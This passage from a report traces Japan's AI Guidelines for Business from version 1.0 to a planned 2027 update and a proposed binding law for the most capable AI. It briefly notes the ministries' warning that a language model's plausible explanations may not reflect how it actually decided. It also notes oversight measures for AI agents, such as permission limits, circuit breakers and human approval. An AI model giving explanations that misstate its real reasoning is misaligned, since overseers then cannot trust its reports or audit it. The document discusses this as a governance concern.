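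Hirano defended soft law with the example of mask-wearing during the pandemic, which most people in Japan accepted without a legal order. But he conceded that Japan still had to show that voluntary rules would work for AI. His caution was sensible because testing a model for bias, unlike wearing a mask, is usually not visible to other people.

The members left the final changes to Sudo and Watanabe. The ministries reported version 1.0 to the AI Strategy Council on 19 April 2024 and published it the same day, according to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

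### What version 1.0 contains

The AI Guidelines for Business have a main text and an appendix. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (2024), a set of slides by METI official Yusuke Iino, describes the main text as the "why" (the society Japan wants) and the "what" (what companies should do to bring it about), and the appendix as the "how".

The guidelines divide businesses into three roles. An AI developer builds and tests models and systems, an AI provider puts them into a product or service, and an AI business user uses that product or service at work. One company can have more than one role. The guidelines assign no tasks to people who use AI outside business or are affected by someone else's AI, although companies have some responsibilities towards them. Including business users was a change from METI's older text, which set no targets for users.

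The main text begins with three values from the Social Principles: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Ten common guiding principles follow. The ministries expanded the Social Principles' original seven to ten by adding safety and splitting "fairness, accountability and transparency" into three. Every company should act on human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. Education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation call for cooperation with the rest of society.

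MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1"* (2025), an official English summary of the next version, explains where the parts came from. The two MIC guidelines went into the common principles and the chapters for each role. METI's Governance Guidelines supplied the structure of the section on AI governance, including the agile cycle. Their action targets and imaginary companies reappear in the appendix, with new examples on generative AI and accounts of how five real companies govern their AI.

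Under the risk-based approach, a company should match its effort to the size and likelihood of the harm. The company judges this itself, since the guidelines don't list high-risk uses. When a commenter asked what level of precaution would be excessive, the ministries replied that it depended on the model and the service. This is the goal-based thinking of METI's earlier groups, and it leaves companies with the same uncertainty.

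The section on advanced AI came from an international process that Japan led. As G7 chair in 2023, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process after the May summit to agree on rules for generative AI. In October, Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023) reported a draft of 11 items for developers. G7 leaders issued a statement on 30 October, and their digital ministers agreed on a wider framework on 1 December, three weeks before the Council received Japan's draft guidelines.

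Version 1.0 lists 12 items from that framework for companies involved with the most advanced AI systems, including generative AI. These companies should look for risks before and after release, publish a system's capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, invest in security and, where technically possible, help people recognise AI-generated content. The first 11 items apply fully only to developers, and other companies follow them as far as appropriate. The twelfth, on promoting trustworthy and responsible use, applies to all of these companies. Developers of advanced AI should also consult the separate Hiroshima code of conduct.

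The appendix includes a checklist for all businesses, another for those involved with advanced AI, and worksheets that companies can adapt. METI's groups had rejected a checklist in 2021, but Sudo and Hirano both praised this one. Hirano compared it to the summary of important points that a buyer receives before signing a contract.

### Fairness in a hiring system

The appendix describes a company that uses AI to help screen job applications. Its development department is the developer, its systems and personnel-development departments are the provider, and the recruitment departments across the corporate group are the business users. The applicants are outside the three roles.

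All three roles should aim to remove unfair bias based on characteristics such as race, gender, nationality, age and religion, and should consider having people make some of the decisions. The developer trains the model on past application forms and hiring results, which may reflect recruiters' old preferences. Under the guidelines, the developer should therefore manage data quality, use representative data and check the system for unfair bias. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody can remove bias completely. The developer should also consider whether bias could enter through each technical component of the model.

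The provider then looks for bias from other sources, such as outside services connected to the system. It regularly evaluates the model's inputs, outputs and grounds for decisions. It also considers whether the product could improperly narrow the recruiters' choices, for example by hiding low-scoring applications.

The recruiters should enter fair data, watch for bias in their own prompts and take responsibility for how they use the results. Because they are judging individuals, they should also, under the principle of accountability, apply reasonable human judgement and be ready to explain the outcome. They should have a contact point for questions, within reason.

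This is more complete than METI's earlier loan-screening questions, because it also assigns tasks to the people who act on the score. But as before, the guidelines set no maximum difference between the success rates of men and women. An applicant who suspects discrimination can ask for an explanation, but the guidelines give no right to one and no way to refuse AI screening. At the March meeting, Hirano had mentioned that the White House's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with opting out of AI interviews, and suggested that Japan should learn from it.

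## Revisions, reorganised groups and the turn towards binding law, late 2024 to December 2026

MIC and METI treat the AI Guidelines for Business as a "living document". They update it about once or twice a year without a fixed schedule, according to slides METI presented in July 2025. Version 1.01 appeared on 22 November 2024, version 1.1 on 28 March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Another update is due in late March 2027. The government has also passed an AI law, which has no penalties, and is now preparing to add them.

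### What the revisions changed

Version 1.01 was a minor update. In the following fiscal year (April 2025 to March 2026), the ministries skipped the mid-year update and saved all their changes for March.

Version 1.1 sorted AI risks into technical risks, which mostly arise from AI systems themselves, and social risks, which are existing problems that AI can worsen. It classed discriminatory output as a technical risk, a classification the ministries corrected a year later. MIC's two groups had discussed the version 1.1 revision on 7 March 2025 (MIC, *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第30回） AIガバナンス検討会（第26回） 合同会議 議事概要*, 2025).

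Version 1.2 was a larger revision, for which the secretariat considered more than 150 comments. Its main addition was material on AI that acts with some independence. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the official English translation from MIC and METI, defines an AI agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". It defines physical AI as a system that takes in information through sensors, uses a model to work out how to reach an objective people have set, and acts on the result without human intervention. The Japanese definition of physical AI is narrower, according to the small news site 日本時事新聞 in *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). It requires the system to move, handle or work on things in the real world through motors or similar devices. The English text is only provisional, so the Japanese definition is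 safer to use.

Expert members seem to have influenced the wording. MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回） 議事概要* (2026) records that at a meeting on 16 February 2026, Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN argued that autonomy is a matter of degree, and an MIC official said that a note could cover this. The published text has a footnote explaining that "autonomy" includes systems with only a certain degree of it. Another footnote describes agentic AI, in which several agents work together towards a goal, but the ministries mostly left its risks for later.

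The new risks include unintended actions, more points for attackers to target, systems too complex to control easily, and malicious code written with an agent's help. An agent connected to outside systems could also send them a company's internal data.

The ministries added safeguards for each of the guidelines' three roles. In one of their new examples, an agent that suggests and books travel, the developer should minimise the data the agent handles and check that nobody has tampered with the model. The provider should limit the tools and systems the agent can reach, give it suitable permissions and build in a way for people to intervene. The company using the agent should regularly check the record of its actions and have a person make the decision when the output could cause serious harm. Providers of physical AI should also delete data left on the hardware.

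The ministries also warned that the plausible reasons a language model gives for a decision may not reflect how it reached that decision. Asking an agent to explain itself is therefore a poor way to audit it.

Other changes dealt with older complaints. MIC and METI reclassified discriminatory output as an ethical and legal risk, reasoning that technical features alone do not determine whether an output is discriminatory. They also deleted advice to developers that presented retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy for bias, because the database that the model consults before answering could also be biased. In the 2024 consultation, BSA and the AI Governance Association had asked for a list of high-risk uses. Version 1.2 refers readers to the list in the EU's AI Act but does not adopt it.

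Companies had also complained that they did not know which role they had. The ministries clarified that training a finished model further counts as development, so a company that does this and sells the result is both a developer and a provider.

The appendix now has 11 accounts of AI governance in practice, ten from companies and one from the city of Kobe, as listed in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）概要* (2026). The two new accounts are from IBM and Amazon Web Services. Six of the ten companies also have staff on MIC's AI Governance Group, so the selection is more convenient than representative.

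### Who revises the guidelines now

In fiscal 2025, MIC separated its two groups, which had been meeting jointly. The AI Governance Group now does most of the work on the guidelines, and its parent, the Conference toward AI Network Society, approves important decisions. The two groups still met together on 12 March 2026 to discuss the final draft of version 1.2.

MIC's secretariat paper for that meeting lists 25 Conference members, excluding advisers, down from 40, and 32 AI Governance Group members, up from 24. Only five people sat on both. Susumu Hirano still chaired the AI Governance Group, and Osamu Sudo still chaired the Conference.

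Eleven of the AI Governance Group's 32 members work for technology or telecoms companies. Five work for American companies: Google, Meta (through Facebook Japan), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM. The other six work for Fujitsu, SoftBank, Rakuten, KDDI, NEC and NTT Data. The AI Governance Association, whose members include companies, also has a seat.

Consumers have fewer representatives. Tamayo Kimura represents Shufuren, the housewives' federation, and Noriko Kondo comes from a group that helps older people use digital technology. Kimura attended the March 2025 meeting as a member of the Conference, which approves updates, but is now only on the AI Governance Group. That leaves Kondo as the only Conference member from such a group. Google and Microsoft also lost their places on the Conference, although other large companies kept theirs.

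At the February 2026 meeting, Kondo asked for the guidelines to include more from the user's point of view and brought up the risk of sexual and unethical content. Kimura pointed out that people are affected by AI they do not know they are using, and wanted companies to dispose of personal information they no longer need. Hirano called these important points for future work. Shuya Hayashi of Nagoya University worried instead that adding ever more risks to the guidelines could restrict companies too much.

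Consumers gained little from version 1.2. A marked-up copy shows that the ministries even removed a footnote directing consumers to the Consumer Affairs Agency's handbook on generative AI.

METI's Business Guidelines Group is smaller, with 15 members in March 2026, several of whom had advised METI since 2021. Toshiya Watanabe was still its chair at that time. METI's Information Economy Division, which had run the earlier groups, has handed the work to the AI Industry Strategy Office in another division.

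Japan AISI has joined the two ministries in the secretariat. The government set up the institute within IPA in February 2024 to study AI safety standards and evaluation, and it has published guides on evaluating AI systems and testing them with simulated attacks. PwC, which was previously a contractor only for MIC, has replaced Boston Consulting Group at METI, so the same firm now helps prepare the papers for both ministries' groups.

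### How many companies use the guidelines

The ministries now have figures on take-up, which METI lacked for its Governance Guidelines. From 15 October to 7 November 2025, they surveyed companies belonging to five associations: the Japan Deep Learning Association, the Japan Information Technology Services Industry Association, the Japan Institute of Information Technology, the AI Governance Association and the ITU Association of Japan. Among respondents, 81% knew of the guidelines, up from 79% a year earlier, and 46% had used them in their AI governance, up from 40%. The most common uses were writing internal rules, sharing the guidelines as a reference and identifying the company's main risks.

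The rise in use is weak evidence that the guidelines are spreading. The 2024 survey had only 80 responses, so even if the sample had been random, its margin of error would have been about 11 percentage points either way. The survey also grew from three associations in 2024 to five in 2025, and one of the two added was the AI Governance Association, whose members are probably unusually interested in the subject.

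Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University made a similar point at the March 2026 meeting, recorded in MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026). He said the survey had mainly reached the companies the guidelines are aimed at, all of which should ideally be using them, so he wanted MIC to present the result as a sign that take-up was only halfway to where it should be. Fujimoto, an MIC official, agreed and added that awareness looked high because the survey had gone to IT-related associations. Awareness was lower among local governments, which the ministries had also surveyed.

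The secretariat had not defined "use" either, and left respondents to interpret it. The lawyer Takafumi Ochiai thought this could make the figure too low, because some companies follow industry standards that incorporate parts of the guidelines, such as a security standard for financial firms. The survey cannot show whether he is right, how many small firms or companies outside IT use the guidelines, or whether using them makes AI safer.

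Respondents and expert members complained that the guidelines were too long, vague and hard to search. One said words like "appropriate" left readers unsure what to do, and another wanted advice on where a company of a given size should start. METI responded with a short guide for beginners and MIC with a chatbot.

Incentives are harder to fix. Because nothing forces companies to comply, one commenter proposed a benefit for those that do. The secretariat suggested an award for best practice, a modest idea given that METI's groups had been discussing procurement and corporate governance rules since 2021.

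### The update planned for March 2027

Work on the next version began on 30 October 2026, when the AI Governance Group met online. The secretariat admitted that version 1.2 covered agents only at a basic level and had simply added them to the existing text. It proposed to set out what each role should do in six areas: permissions and misuse; control of autonomous action; the soundness of what an agent learns and remembers; connections with other services and agents; safety; and preventing overreliance. The table gives some examples reported by 日本時事新聞.

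| Safeguard | Developer | Provider | Business user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Restrict the data the model consults | Give the agent as little access to tools as possible | Check regularly that the agent stays within its permissions |
| Stopping abnormal behaviour | Build in a "circuit breaker" that halts the system | Monitor the whole service | Decide in advance how to stop it |
| Human approval | Build the model to allow for it | Supply a function for requesting approval | Design the approval procedure |

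The proposal partly addresses a question Hayashi raised in February. He said the guidelines relied on periodic checks by people, whereas an agent that changes while in use might need real-time technical monitoring and a way to cut it off. Fujimoto thought then that the provider's responsibilities could become too broad and the ministries might need a fourth role, the AI operator. Hirano was wary of changing the basic structure because the government and companies already relied on the three roles, which the October proposal keeps.

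It also gives business users a lot to do, including log checks, staff training and procedures for escalating problems. A large company with its own IT department could manage this, but a small firm or town office might not. The secretariat seems aware of this, as it asked members which measures would be hard to carry out.

For physical AI, the proposed measures include emergency stop buttons, physical limits on movement, safety devices that work independently of the software, and testing in simulation. The secretariat also wants to shorten the seven-page introduction, put the company examples in a separate volume, and add more examples from small firms and from companies that only use AI.

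A new nine-member working group under Nakagawa is reviewing how the guidelines classify AI's risks. The secretariat's papers were not published for any of the group's three meetings, according to 日本時事新聞, and MIC also kept the proposed revision of the risks off the public page for the October meeting.

The ministries have also widened the survey. On 7 October 2026 they began contacting members of 14 associations under MIC and 18 under METI, along with local governments. The AI Governance Group expects to meet once or twice more before the Conference considers the update in early March 2027.

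### How the AI Act changed the guidelines' standing

Japan's AI Act passed on 28 May 2025. Part of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office. The Act promotes AI research and use while addressing the risks of AI, but has no penalties for companies. Under Article 16, the government can study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice.

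Article 13 of the Act requires the government to issue a guideline on the proper development and use of AI. The AI Strategic Headquarters, a government body created by the Act, adopted it on 19 December 2025. The guideline covers everyone involved with AI and encourages voluntary action. Under it, companies should also draw on international standards and existing guidelines. The AI Guidelines for Business are among these, and they give businesses the detail that the general guideline lacks. Version 1.2 still describes them as non-binding.

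Hirano, who had been on the panel that prepared the law, argued at the March meeting that the Act nevertheless made them more important. Under Article 7, companies that use AI in their business "must cooperate" with government measures, while researchers and the public need only try to. The government has told parliament that companies also have only a duty to try. Hirano accepted this but thought the stronger wording mattered.

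The guidelines could also acquire legal force through the courts. Souichirou Kozuka of Gakushuin University said that developers of self-driving cars worry about civil and even criminal liability after an accident. He argued that liability usually depends on negligence, so a developer that has followed socially accepted procedures should not be liable, and the guidelines could describe those procedures. Hirano agreed that they could become the ordinary standard by which courts judge a developer's conduct. There are few AI cases to test this, but if the two professors are right, a company could face consequences for ignoring the voluntary guidelines.

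METI has also begun to deal with compensation for victims, a problem its groups had left unsolved in 2021. By March 2026 it had consulted the public on draft guidance about how existing civil liability rules apply to AI. Ochiai wanted the next version of the guidelines to take account of this guidance, and Fujimoto said the secretariat would consider how to do so.

### The proposal for binding duties

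In 2021 METI's groups judged binding rules across all sectors unnecessary for the time being. A Cabinet Office working group is now proposing an exception for the most capable AI. It first met on 28 October 2026 and considered draft duties on 11 November, as 日本時事新聞 reported. A fuller outline followed on 18 November.

Under the outline, the law would apply to providers of AI capable enough to play a central part in serious harm. The working group is concerned with cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes major disruption. The law would also cover foreign companies whose AI has a certain level of use in Japan.

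These providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information from them, recommend measures and issue orders. Japan AISI, which already evaluates models, would get a larger role. A provider would face penalties if it failed to report or defied the government, but not simply for developing dangerous AI or neglecting safety. The outline is unclear about what counts as defiance, since it attaches penalties to breaking an order in one passage and to ignoring a recommendation in another.

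One of the working group's reasons is that some companies did not cooperate with a government inquiry under Article 16, which was a failure of the voluntary system. The outline does not name the companies or describe the inquiry, so it is hard to tell how serious this was. But it is a more direct argument for compulsory reporting than any METI's groups had in 2021.

Six companies gave the working group their views on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google opposed duties that apply before a product's release and wanted incident reporting limited, for example, to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, asked that foreign providers face the same rules as Japanese ones. The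 Cabinet Office did not publish the submissions from OpenAI's Japanese arm or Sakana AI.

The outline gives each side something. It covers foreign providers and promises to protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate paperwork. Companies would report harm after it happens, much as Google wanted, but the government could also demand information when there is only a threat of serious harm.

Most companies would remain under voluntary guidance. The working group considers a general law on all AI risks inappropriate and wants existing laws and guidelines to deal with the remaining risks. It is also reluctant to place the same duties on companies that only build another firm's regulated AI into their services. A company that screens job applicants with AI would therefore probably not gain any new legal duties or have to give applicants new rights.

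By 29 November the government had settled the outline of an amendment covering safety duties, incident reports and penalties, according to a Kyodo report carried by the Chinese news portal Sina. The working group's outline had left open how capable an AI system must be to fall under the law, how large the penalties would be and when a bill would go to parliament.
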